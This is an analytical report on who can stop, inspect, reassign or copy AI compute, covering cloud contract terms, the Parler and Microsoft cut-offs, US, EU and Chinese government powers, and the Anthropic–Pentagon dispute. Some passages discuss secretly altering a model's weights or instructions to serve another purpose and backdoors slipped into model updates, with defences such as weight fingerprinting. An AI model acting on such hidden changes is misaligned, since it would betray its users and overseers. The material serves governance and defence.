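| Suspension | "Immediately upon notice" for a security risk, possible liability, a material breach, nonpayment or insolvency | 24 hours to correct misuse, but Google "may immediately Suspend" in several cases | "Immediately" for a material violation by a customer with reserved machines |
| Termination | "For any reason" with 30 days' notice | "For its convenience" with 30 days' notice | For a material violation, from the end of that month |
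| Provider's access to content | Only "as necessary to maintain or provide the Services" or obey the law | May review customers' data when it investigates misuse | May "access, read, preserve, and disclose any information" to enforce its terms, among other reasons |
| Data return | 30 days to retrieve data after a no-fault termination, if the customer has paid | Access ends with the agreement unless another term extends it | Customer must export data before the account closes |
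| Service credits | None during a suspension | Separate service-level terms | At most half of the month's bill |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees, and no damages for unavailability | 12 months' fees, and no lost revenue or profit | 12 months' fees |

Google's 24-hour grace period for violations of its acceptable use policy protects customers less than it appears to. Google can also suspend a customer immediately for breaching a list of restrictions, which forbids the same violations.

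Acceptable use policies are also broad. Google Cloud (2025) forbids customers from violating "the legal rights of others." CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) lets the company act against any use it decides the policy covers, even one the policy doesn't describe. In practice, the provider decides first whether a customer has broken the rules, and the customer can dispute that decision only afterward.

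The terms can change quickly. AWS can revise its agreement by posting a new version, and CoreWeave can do so without telling customers. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) describes Google's September 2026 update. Google can now suspend a customer that pays in arrears if it reasonably sees a risk of nonpayment, and can terminate immediately for a material breach that the customer can't cure. An assessor should keep a dated copy of the terms that applied.

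AWS doesn't promise the 30-day retrieval period when it ends an account for cause, so AI developers have more reason to store checkpoints elsewhere. If Google suspends a project's sole owner, Google Cloud suspends the project too. Having at least two owners for every project reduces this risk.

Customers get few rights to inspect the provider in return. Large cloud providers usually put audit rights in separate data-protection terms and satisfy them mainly by sharing outside auditors' reports. CoreWeave's public terms let a customer audit the company's system logs, but only in a dispute about those terms, such as a claim for service credits.

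### What a large customer can negotiate

OpenAI got very different conditions from the same GPU cloud. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, covers bare-metal servers. CoreWeave may suspend service only to obey a legal order or a regulator's binding demand, for outages both companies have agreed to, for events beyond its control, for overdue bills that OpenAI doesn't dispute, or at OpenAI's request.

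If OpenAI breaks the acceptable use policy, CoreWeave can claim compensation but can't end the contract. CoreWeave isn't allowed to read, use or share OpenAI's data unless the law requires it. OpenAI may test CoreWeave's systems for security weaknesses, as long as it gives CoreWeave the results.

CoreWeave can still terminate for other serious breaches or for insolvency, but it has to keep the servers running for a transition period while OpenAI pays. CoreWeave redacted the length of that period in the published copy. After the transition, CoreWeave may remove OpenAI's software and data and give the machines to another customer.

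The main text of such a contract may not settle a question, so an assessor should ask for every attachment. In the OpenAI agreement, order forms and exhibits override the main text wherever they conflict. CoreWeave's agreement with Meta has separate exhibits on security, acceptable use, maintenance and service levels. Notice periods vary between private deals, including SpaceX's with Anthropic.

### Four combinations of right and ability

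| Lever | Contract term | Provider's position |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend an AWS account (stop) | AWS may do so after a material breach | Right and ability |
| Read files that a Google customer encrypted with a key Google doesn't hold (inspect) | Google may review data when it investigates misuse | Right without ability |
| Switch off OpenAI's servers at CoreWeave (stop) | CoreWeave may not, outside the listed exceptions | Ability without right |
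| Give those servers to another customer (reassign) | CoreWeave may do so only after termination and the transition period | Ability without right until then, both afterward |
| Copy any unencrypted files that OpenAI stores with CoreWeave (copy) | CoreWeave may not, unless the law requires it | Ability without right |
| Read data on another company's cloud (inspect) | No contract covers it | Neither |

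When AWS suspended the social network Parler in 2021, it had both the right and the ability to do so. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI is the clearest example of a provider having the ability without the right. CoreWeave supplies the servers and the technicians who repair them, so it could almost certainly turn the servers off, but there is no public evidence that it has done so in breach of the contract.

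Microsoft's dealings with Israel's defense ministry include examples of the other two combinations. Microsoft (2025) said its terms bind the ministry's use of its technology and prohibit mass surveillance, but that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers. Microsoft therefore has a right to object to misuse on those servers but no means of detecting it. The ministry also runs government systems on other companies' clouds, under those companies' contracts. Microsoft can't see into those clouds either, and has neither the right nor the ability to control the data there.

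These positions can change without anyone having physical access to a machine. If OpenAI stopped paying undisputed bills, CoreWeave would gain the right to shut off service, which it already had the technical ability to do. A tenant that turns on confidential computing and keeps the keys itself can prevent a provider from inspecting the workload, even though the provider still has the contractual right to do so.

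### How AWS removed Parler

Parler had about 15 million accounts and did little moderation. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, AWS told it that its moderation was inadequate and that its content posed a risk to public safety. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) sets out how quickly the rest happened:

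- On January 9, AWS announced that it would suspend Parler at 11:59 p.m. the next day.
- During the night of January 10, it cut off the service.
- On the morning of January 11, Parler sued and asked for an emergency order to restore it.
- On January 14, Judge Barbara Rothstein held a hearing by video.
- On January 21, she refused the request.

To win a preliminary injunction, a company normally has to show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer harm that money can't repair, that the balance of hardship favors it, and that the order would serve the public interest. Courts in that part of the country also accept a weaker legal case if the hardship falls much more heavily on the company asking for the order. Rothstein found that Parler met neither test.

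Parler argued that the contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. Judge Rothstein pointed to the next clause, which let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend. Parler didn't deny that some posts broke AWS's rules, and it acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence. It claimed that AWS had conspired to help Parler's rival Twitter, but Rothstein found no evidence that the two companies had acted together, and AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service.

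Parler said the shutdown threatened it with extinction, which can count as irreparable harm. But Parler also conceded that damages could compensate for much of its loss, and Rothstein said this substantially weakened its claim. She also found that the public interest did not favor forcing AWS to host violent content. She didn't dismiss the lawsuit, so her ruling settled only whether AWS had to restore the service while the case continued.

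On the day of the ruling, Parler still had only a bare-bones website that relied on a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*). The network returned with a new host in mid-February, about five weeks after the suspension.

AWS has since narrowed the termination clause that Rothstein relied on. It can now terminate immediately for a breach only if the customer can't fix the breach or hasn't fixed it within 30 days of being suspended. This would have helped Parler very little, because AWS can still suspend a customer at once, which also makes the service unavailable to its users.

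### Why time favors whoever holds the lever

Parler's case moved quickly for a lawsuit, but ten days passed between the filing and the ruling. A training run on 100,000 GPUs would lose 24 million GPU-hours in that time. The provider can suspend an account in minutes and leave it suspended during the lawsuit, so the delay harms the tenant even if it eventually wins.

Service credits rarely make up for this. Suppose a company pays CoreWeave $30 million a month under the public terms and runs a service that earns $90 million a month. A ten-day outage would lose it about $30 million in revenue. The most it could receive is a $15 million credit toward future bills, and only if it asked within ten days and sent server logs showing the failure. A customer that CoreWeave had locked out might be unable to get those logs. If the customer's own violation of the terms caused the outage, the customer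 would get no credit.

A wrongly suspended customer could win a lawsuit for damages and still recover little under terms like AWS's. AWS caps its liability at 12 months' fees and excludes lost revenue and any liability for unavailability, apart from service credits. The customer might argue that this makes an injunction more necessary, since damages would not repair the harm. Parler, however, weakened its case for an injunction by conceding that damages could compensate for much of its harm.

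Notice helps a tenant only if the tenant has somewhere else to run its workloads. Thirty days is ample time to copy a 2-terabyte model, but probably not enough to find another 100,000 connected GPUs. An assessor should compare the notice period with the time the tenant would need to find machines and move to them.

### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit

A provider can lose its advantage if it acts slowly or in public. In May 2025, Microsoft said it had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents, with help from an outside firm, and found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

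On August 6, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services that the unit used.

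Smith wrote that Microsoft had relied on its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Without looking at the stored files, Microsoft found support in these records for parts of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The earlier review had found nothing wrong, but it had no such detailed accusation to check.

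Smith wrote that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments." This describes a limit on what Microsoft was allowed to do. The company may still have had the technical means to read the files, depending partly on who held the encryption keys.

The recordings were reportedly gone before Microsoft acted. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes *The Guardian* as reporting that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions, so the public evidence doesn't establish where the data went.

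Fifty days passed between the article and Microsoft's announcement. A customer transferring data at 10 gigabits per second could move about 5,400 terabytes in that time. Disabling the services stopped the unit from using them, but gave Microsoft no control over any copies of the data stored elsewhere.

Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that Microsoft had completed the investigation in June 2026 and promised tighter controls on work with national security agencies. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* notes that the final findings matched those of September and that nobody had examined the contents of the military data. Claims about what the unit stored therefore still rely on the newspaper's sources.

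The cut-off may also have affected people outside the dispute. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (2026) relays a report that the restrictions were complicating a US prosecution over the October 7 attacks, in which the defendant had asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings. The account is thin and the case is continuing, but a provider that disables a customer's storage could plausibly disrupt access to records a court needs.

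### What restrains a provider

Publicity can get a suspended service restored faster than a court can. Google repeatedly suspended SSLMate, a small company that manages security certificates for websites. CIO Influence reports that after the latest suspension, the company's appeal was refused automatically, but Google restored the service once the owner described the problem on social media. One customer's connection had kept working through every suspension, even though it depended on the suspended project, so a provider's standard way of stopping an account may not stop everything.

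Public pressure can also push a provider to cut a customer off. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* attributes Microsoft's action to outside journalism and the legal review that followed, and says the company was alarmed that its European servers exposed it to EU law. A provider weighs the reputational and legal risks of keeping a customer against those of dropping it.

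A provider has a stronger financial reason not to suspend a large customer. In nearly any suspension, OpenAI doesn't have to pay for the services CoreWeave fails to deliver, unless OpenAI's own breach led to a legal order. If CoreWeave deliberately shut off the servers in breach of the contract, OpenAI could also argue that this was willful misconduct, to which neither the liability cap nor the exclusion of lost revenue applies. Damages could then far exceed the rent. AWS, by contrast, can keep charging an ordinary customer during a suspension.

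Courts can order a provider to restore service, and Google's terms expressly preserve each side's ability to seek such orders. A tenant like OpenAI would start from a much better position than Parler, because its contract forbids suspension for misuse. It could also prepare its filings in advance and ask a judge to block a suspension before it happens. Parler had more than a day's warning but sued only after the shutdown, and its request for an order without a hearing lacked a required statement about notifying AWS.

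A court order to restore service is most useful before the provider reassigns the machines. If the provider has already wiped them and given them to another customer, complying may mean evicting that customer or finding equivalent machines, and either could take weeks. The tenant's lawyers should therefore first ask the judge to forbid the provider from reassigning the hardware or deleting the data, even if the argument over restoring service takes longer.

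## Weighing government and court orders

Courts and governments can order a provider to act against a tenant, even where the contract forbids it. Such an order usually works through a company that already has the means to carry it out. A utility can obey an order to cut power, as under the Texas grid rules, and a chip maker could obey one to track chips, as under the proposed Chip Security Act. Neither could hand over a tenant's prompts. For each order, an assessor should ask which company the government can compel and what that company is able to do.

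Governments usually claim authority over what happens on their territory and over their own companies anywhere. Richardson and colleagues compared American and Chinese data center operators by investment and found only American ones in 26 countries and only Chinese ones in 8. A developer that rents from an American cloud in one of those 26 countries should expect its provider to receive both local and American orders.

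### The main American powers

| Power | Who can receive the order | What it can achieve | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant, including for data abroad under the CLOUD Act | Anyone in the United States who holds the evidence; cloud and communications companies under US jurisdiction, for data anywhere | Inspect, copy; seizing the machines also stops them | A judge must find probable cause |
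| Section 702 surveillance | Communications and cloud companies and, since 2024, others with access to the equipment | Inspect, copy | Targets must be foreigners outside the country |
| Sanctions | American people and companies | Stop | The president must declare an emergency over a largely foreign threat |
| Defense Production Act | Companies able to supply what the government needs | Reassign | The order must serve national defense and can't force anyone to take a job |

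The CLOUD Act of 2018 ended a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. A provider under US jurisdiction must now hand over data it controls, wherever it keeps the data. The provider has 14 days to object if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and compliance might break the law of a country that has an agreement under the act, such as the United Kingdom. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval. He said this had never happened.

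The act covers companies that offer communications, storage or computing to the public. Model weights in cloud storage probably fall within it, although Congress was mainly thinking of emails and documents. A landlord that only provides the building probably isn't covered, so police would need an ordinary warrant to search the site. Such a warrant works only inside the United States. A judge can forbid a cloud provider from telling the customer about an order.

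Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies compel American companies to help collect foreigners' communications. A special court approves the program's rules each year but doesn't approve each target. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to help so that it covers any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants. The change followed a secret ruling in favor of a company that, according to *The New York Times*, ran a data center. A landlord, carrier or maintenance contractor could now receive an order. The Justice Department promised to apply the wording narrowly, but critics objected that the text is much broader. A landlord with keys to the hall and no passwords could let agents reach the equipment but couldn't decrypt anything for them.

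The 2024 law extended Section 702 only until April 20, 2026, so an assessor should check the current statute for later extensions. A lapse wouldn't end the surveillance at once, because existing orders can continue until the court's annual approval runs out.

Sanctions work differently, because they forbid companies to serve someone. When the Treasury Department adds a person or company to a list, Americans must freeze the target's property and stop doing business with it unless they get a license. This can cut a tenant off from its cloud provider, chip supplier and bank at once. In peacetime, the government can freeze a foreign owner's GPUs under these powers, but it generally can't take ownership of them.

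The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to letting the government commandeer computing capacity. It lets the president require a company to accept national defense contracts and perform them ahead of other work. The government could use it to claim GPUs that a cloud had promised to a tenant, and the act protects the cloud from liability for breaking other contracts to comply. But under Commerce Department rules, a company may refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer that won't meet its regular terms of sale. Congress has to renew most of the act periodically, so an assessor should check that it is in force.

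### A European and a Chinese power

The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation, which took effect in August 2026, resembles the CLOUD Act. Authorities in one member state can order a company that offers services in the EU to produce data, wherever it stores the data. The company has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. A judge must approve orders for content, which are generally limited to crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The regulation doesn't require companies to decrypt anything.

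China's 2017 National Intelligence Law is much less specific. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. It doesn't require a judge's approval or set out a way to challenge a request in court. The telecom company Huawei has argued, citing lawyers' opinions, that the law doesn't oblige it to install backdoors or bind its subsidiaries abroad. That reading may be right, but a foreign tenant can't easily test it. A Chinese operator with staff and assets in China would also have strong reasons to comply with a request.

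### When monitoring becomes a government search

A government could also require cloud providers to watch for dangerous training runs. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, examines whether this would violate the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment. The amendment bars unreasonable searches by the government, but not by a private company acting for its own reasons. A company counts as a government agent if it searches mainly to help the government, though federal courts apply different tests for this.

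Lu draws on cases about child sexual abuse images. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but not to look for them. One appeals court accepted that Facebook searched for its own business reasons. Another found that Google was not a government agent because no law compelled its scanning.

Lu applied the same reasoning to a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, which would have required cloud providers to report when they knew a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Lu concluded that the rule would not make providers government agents, because it didn't require them to search for anything. A duty to examine training data or open encrypted files could make them agents. The leading providers don't publicly do this now, so they would struggle to argue that they were doing it for business reasons.

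Automated monitoring creates a further problem when a cloud's software flags a training run and officials then open files that no employee has viewed. In the image cases, two appeals courts held that officials who opened such files went beyond the company's own search, while two others disagreed. The officials' search is legally safer if an employee checks the files first. But the more checking a company does to satisfy the government, the more it looks like the government's agent.

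The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Encrypting data shows that the customer wanted privacy, and Lu argues that it also helps make the expectation reasonable, much as locking a briefcase does. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption can't create such an expectation, because the Fourth Amendment limits the government's access to things rather than its ability to understand them. Courts haven't settled the question for data in the cloud. Lu expects weaker protection for usage figures, which a customer necessarily shares with the provider.

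Even if courts adopted Lu's view, the government could still search with a warrant. That view may also give little protection to foreign tenants, the main subject of the proposed rule. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's property in Mexico from a search by American agents.

### Two customers cut off under sanctions

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), over the court's investigations of Israel. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address, so he had moved to the Swiss service Proton Mail. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the ICC and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection.

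The accounts may be compatible, since Microsoft's denial concerns the court and the news report concerns one official. Microsoft's statement doesn't make clear whether its own staff or the court's administrators closed the account. Either may have been able to, because an organization's administrators can normally disable a user themselves. In October the ICC confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source product.

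On July 18, 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Nayara said Microsoft cut off its email and other services a few days later without notice, although Nayara had paid for them. It sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had relied on its own reading of European sanctions and that neither American nor Indian law required the cutoff. Microsoft said it was discussing continued service with the EU, and it had restored access by July 30.

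Microsoft gave little public explanation, so it is unclear whether the sanctions required the cutoff or the company was being cautious. The European rules could affect an Indian customer of an American company because Microsoft also has subsidiaries, staff and sales in Europe. An assessor should therefore list the provider's home country, the location of the servers, and every other country where the provider does substantial business. Both cases involved office software, but sanctions can apply to cloud accounts in the same way.

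### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, was partly about what a supplier can do to a model after delivery. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would exclude the company as a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

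On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The General Services Administration announced that it would immediately remove Claude from its AI platform, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks. These agencies controlled their own systems, so they could stop using Claude without Anthropic's help.

Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The company challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) summarizes what each side said about Anthropic's control.

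| What Anthropic might do | The government's argument | Evidence in the California case |
|---|---|---|
| Shut Claude off during an operation | "Reasonably likely," according to a Pentagon official on March 17; the official's next statement, a week later, left this out | Anthropic can't access a model after delivery |
| Change Claude after delivery | Claude could "drift" or contain backdoors | A delivered model doesn't change; Anthropic has to supply a complete replacement |
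| Block particular uses | The contract terms amount to an "operational veto" | Anthropic can't see the military's prompts or enforce the terms technically |
| Supply a sabotaged new version | This became the government's main argument | The department and cloud companies test each new model before approving it |

The technical evidence came from Anthropic's own head of public-sector business, but the government offered nothing to rebut it. So Anthropic had a contractual right to forbid certain uses but could not stop them. The companies hosting Claude and the department's administrators were much better placed to switch it off.

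Anthropic could still influence Claude before delivery, because training determines which requests a model refuses. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into such refusals in 2025 while using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve them. A new version could also contain hidden behavior that testing missed. Judge Rita Lin accepted that many technology suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update, but found no evidence that Anthropic was likely to do so.

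On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also held that the law at issue covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement over contract terms. The department could still choose another supplier.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result under the other law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it upheld the exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk. The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks government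 users requested. They also found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, rather than Anthropic's political views, and had given the company a fair chance to respond.

The disagreement is partly about how far judges should defer to the government. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the May hearing, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that AI's unpredictability and the department's lack of trust in Anthropic were sufficient reasons. Lin considered every such model unpredictable and required evidence specific to Anthropic. On the narrower question of remote control, her findings are stronger evidence than the department's first claims, because the government later told her that real-time access was not its "true concern."

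On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

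The California ruling rests on a different law, so the Washington decision didn't cancel it. The government had also appealed Lin's earlier temporary order to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides agreed to wait for the Washington ruling. Lin issued that order on March 26, which was 27 days after agencies began removing Claude.

### What an order cannot supply

An order can't make a provider hand over a key it doesn't have. If only the tenant holds the keys, the government can order the tenant to hand them over, and an American company can't refuse by claiming the right against self-incrimination. But if the tenant and its key server are in a country that won't cooperate, the order may achieve nothing.

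The government could try to make a company build a way into a protected system. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help the bureau unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI withdrew its request after finding another method, so no appeals court decided whether the government could compel Apple to write the software. For an AI cluster, the equivalent might be an order for a cloud company or chip maker to sign new software that exposes protected memory. Lu argues that forcing a provider to write decryption tools would probably violate its freedom of speech. Even if a court disagreed, engineers would need time to write the software, and a tenant that checks attestation reports might refuse to release its keys to the changed machine.

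Officials who seize a data center may also lack the staff to run it. They can stop the work by cutting the power, but running the cluster requires administrator accounts, working software and people who understand both. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, his administration told the companies' own presidents to keep running them for the government. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure illegal within two months.

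An AI cluster may depend even more on its existing staff. Diagnosing one slow start on Lablup's cluster took five organizations. A government could hire contractors, but they would need time to learn the system, particularly if its engineers had resigned or refused to help. The same problem limits Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic. An order might have set aside the contract's restrictions, but removing refusals that Anthropic had trained into Claude would have required engineers able and willing to retrain it.

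## Deciding who has a veto and who could commandeer the compute

Veto power is the ability to stop a workload or deny it capacity. Commandeering power is the ability to use the compute, or the model running on it, for one's own ends against the user's will. An assessor has to judge the two separately, because officials who can cut a data center's power may be unable to run its machines or use the model on them.

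### A matrix of parties and powers

The matrix below covers a tenant that rents a GPU cluster from a cloud provider in a leased building. The tenant encrypts its traffic to the outside world but doesn't use confidential computing. "Alone" means a party needs only its own staff and equipment, whether or not a law or contract allows it. "With others" means another party has to help, knowingly or not. Inspecting means reading code, data or weights, not just measuring electricity or traffic.

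| Party | Stop | Inspect | Reassign | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | With others | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
| Facility operator | Alone | With others | With others | With others |
| Firmware vendor | With others | With others | With others | With others |
| Cloud provider | Alone | Alone | Alone | Alone |
| Carrier | With others | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
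| Tenant | Alone | Alone | Alone, among its own jobs | Alone |

All six parties can help stop the workload, and three can stop it alone. Only the cloud provider and the tenant can copy the model without another party's help.

Details of the site can change these entries. If the tenant turns on confidential computing and keeps its own keys, the provider needs help to inspect or copy the workload, unless it can carry out a physical attack like TEE.fail. A firmware vendor can stop work without help if the software checks its license, and so can a carrier that owns a service's only connection. A facility operator can copy the model without help if all of it is on one unencrypted drive.

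A company marked "alone" may still need several employees to cooperate, as AWS probably would to read a customer's memory. For a very sensitive workload, the assessor should replace the provider's row with one for each team or executive that could act independently.

A tenant that runs another company's model also needs to list that supplier among the parties that could have a veto. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes export controls that cut businesses off from certain models on several cloud platforms at once, because the duty to comply fell on the model supplier. Officials could then restore access for trusted partners through exemptions.

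### Stopping the work, taking the hardware or taking the model

Commandeering can mean taking the machines for other work or taking over the model itself. These have different requirements, and both are harder than stopping the workload.

| Requirement | To stop the workload | To use the hardware for other work | To take over the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | A way to cut either | A steady supply of both | A steady supply of both, at this site or another |
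| Credentials | None, for someone at a breaker | Administrator access to the machines | Access to the weights, and keys if the files are encrypted |
| Firmware | None | Versions that will start the new software | The same |
| Network | A way to cut it | Working links between servers | Working links, and a route for the copy or the answers |
| Weights | None | None from the tenant | A readable copy |
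| Software | None | The new user's own | Programs that fit this model |
| Skilled staff | One technician | People who can run a cluster | The same, plus engineers who can adapt the model |
| Time before discovery | Seconds | Little, because the tenant's job stops | Minutes to weeks for copying, longer for secret use |

Vetoes are common because a workload needs every layer, so losing any one can stop it. Taking over a model requires nearly everything in the last column. Suppose six companies each run one necessary layer, and each has a 50% chance of helping someone take over the model. If they decide independently, the chance that all six help is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If one company runs all six layers, the chance is 50%. These odds are invented, and real companies don't decide independently, since one government order could reach several of them.

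Someone can also take over a model without moving it, by changing its weights or standing instructions so that its answers serve a different purpose. This needs no extra GPUs, and users may not notice. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) recommends computing a fingerprint of the weights right after training and storing it in several safe places. Regularly checking the weights against this fingerprint would reveal changes to them, but not altered instructions or a stolen copy.

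### Hard cases

Suppose a landlord threatens to cut the power unless the tenant runs a job for it. If the tenant complies, the landlord gets the use of the machines, but it still has only a veto. The tenant runs the job with its own credentials and staff, knows about the demand, and can refuse once it has somewhere else to go, so the landlord's control lasts only as long as the threat works.

A provider that gives a tenant's chips to a rival commandeers the hardware but not the model. The tenant can resume elsewhere if it kept a checkpoint outside the provider's reach. But the competitive damage can be twice the tenant's loss. If the rival gets 100,000 of the tenant's GPUs for 30 days, the tenant loses 72 million GPU-hours and the rival gains the same number, so the difference between them shifts by 144 million.

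By contrast, an insider who leaves with the weights can't stop the original service or use its cluster, but can run the model elsewhere. A 2-terabyte model fits in two eight-GPU servers like the one Asad and Grunseid tested, or in one if the insider compresses it. They could rent that much hardware quite easily, but serving millions of users or running a very large team of AI agents would take far more.

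A firm that owns every layer can both veto the use of compute and commandeer it. Google comes fairly close, since it designs chips, runs a cloud and trains its own models, but it depends on utilities and on other companies to manufacture the chips. Outsiders have few vetoes over such a firm, so the assessor needs to know which people inside it can act alone. Forethought recommends that different human teams control different stages of AI development, even after AI can do all the work, and suggests that projects using a lot of compute could require approval from more people.

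### When a veto becomes leverage

A veto gives its holder leverage if the tenant can't last until it finds replacement capacity and the holder can bear its own loss in the meantime. An assessor can estimate this with four numbers:

- N, the days of notice before the cutoff
- E, the days the tenant can last afterward
- R, the days it needs to find new capacity and move there
- H, the days the holder can bear the cost of the cutoff

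The holder has leverage if N + E < R and H > E, where N is the tenant's notice period, E is how long the tenant can last after that, R is how long it needs to move, and H is how long the holder can wait. For example, a tenant with 30 days' notice that can last another 60 days has 90 days to move. If moving takes 180 days, the tenant will have to give in or shut down, provided the holder can wait more than 60 days. If a second provider has reserved machines that the tenant can use within 45 days, the holder has no leverage.

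A service usually has a much smaller E than a training run, because its users can leave within days, while a training checkpoint remains usable. The tenant can increase E by holding cash or spare machines, increase N through its contract, and reduce R by testing its software on another cloud in advance.

H depends partly on whether the holder can also reassign the hardware. A provider that charges $30 million a month gives up $60 million in rent during a 60-day cutoff, plus any damages a court awards. If demand is high and it can rent the machines to someone else within a week, it loses only about $7 million in rent. A landlord that doesn't control the chips can't rent them to someone else. A provider can also depend on its customers. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that such rentals bring in more than half of SpaceX's income.

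The tenant must also believe that giving in will help. If it expects a new demand every month, it has a strong reason to accept the first cutoff and leave.

### Chokepoints and panopticons

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines how states use international networks to exert pressure. It argues that networks for money and information tend to develop hubs because new members gain most by joining where others already are. A state with authority over a hub may be able to collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

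In a data center, these effects correspond to inspecting and stopping. Reassigning and copying have no close equivalent in the theory. A government that cuts a bank off from a payment network doesn't gain the bank's ability to do business, whereas someone who commandeers a cluster can use it.

Farrell and Newman add that a state needs suitable laws and institutions as well as a hub. They found that the United States and its allies together could use both effects on SWIFT, the messaging network through which more than 11,000 financial institutions arranged payments in 2016. On the internet, the United States could demand information from the companies at the hubs, but it had no institutions that could order them to cut off other countries. For cloud computing, the United States now appears to have the legal means to do both, using surveillance law to demand information and sanctions and export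 controls to cut countries off.

Farrell and Newman were arguing against Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected several competing hubs to emerge and thought mutual dependence would make coercion less effective. The leverage rule partly supports both sides, since a tenant may have nowhere else to go while the holder still needs to keep that tenant.

The theory also fits some kinds of compute better than others. Farrell and Newman exclude goods that have many suppliers and need no shared network, and renting a few dozen GPUs nearly fits that description. But few sites have 100,000 connected GPUs to rent, and Cruzes points out that power, cooling and delays limit where compute can move. Nearly all large clouds also depend on a handful of chip designers, so the strongest hub may be chip supply rather than the clouds.

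Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term broadly enough to include any actor that uses its position in a network to gain bargaining advantage, so a company can hold a chokepoint too. The United States does not have a monopoly on chokepoints either. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the European Union had long opposed "kill switch" power but was on the other side of the debate in the Nayara case.

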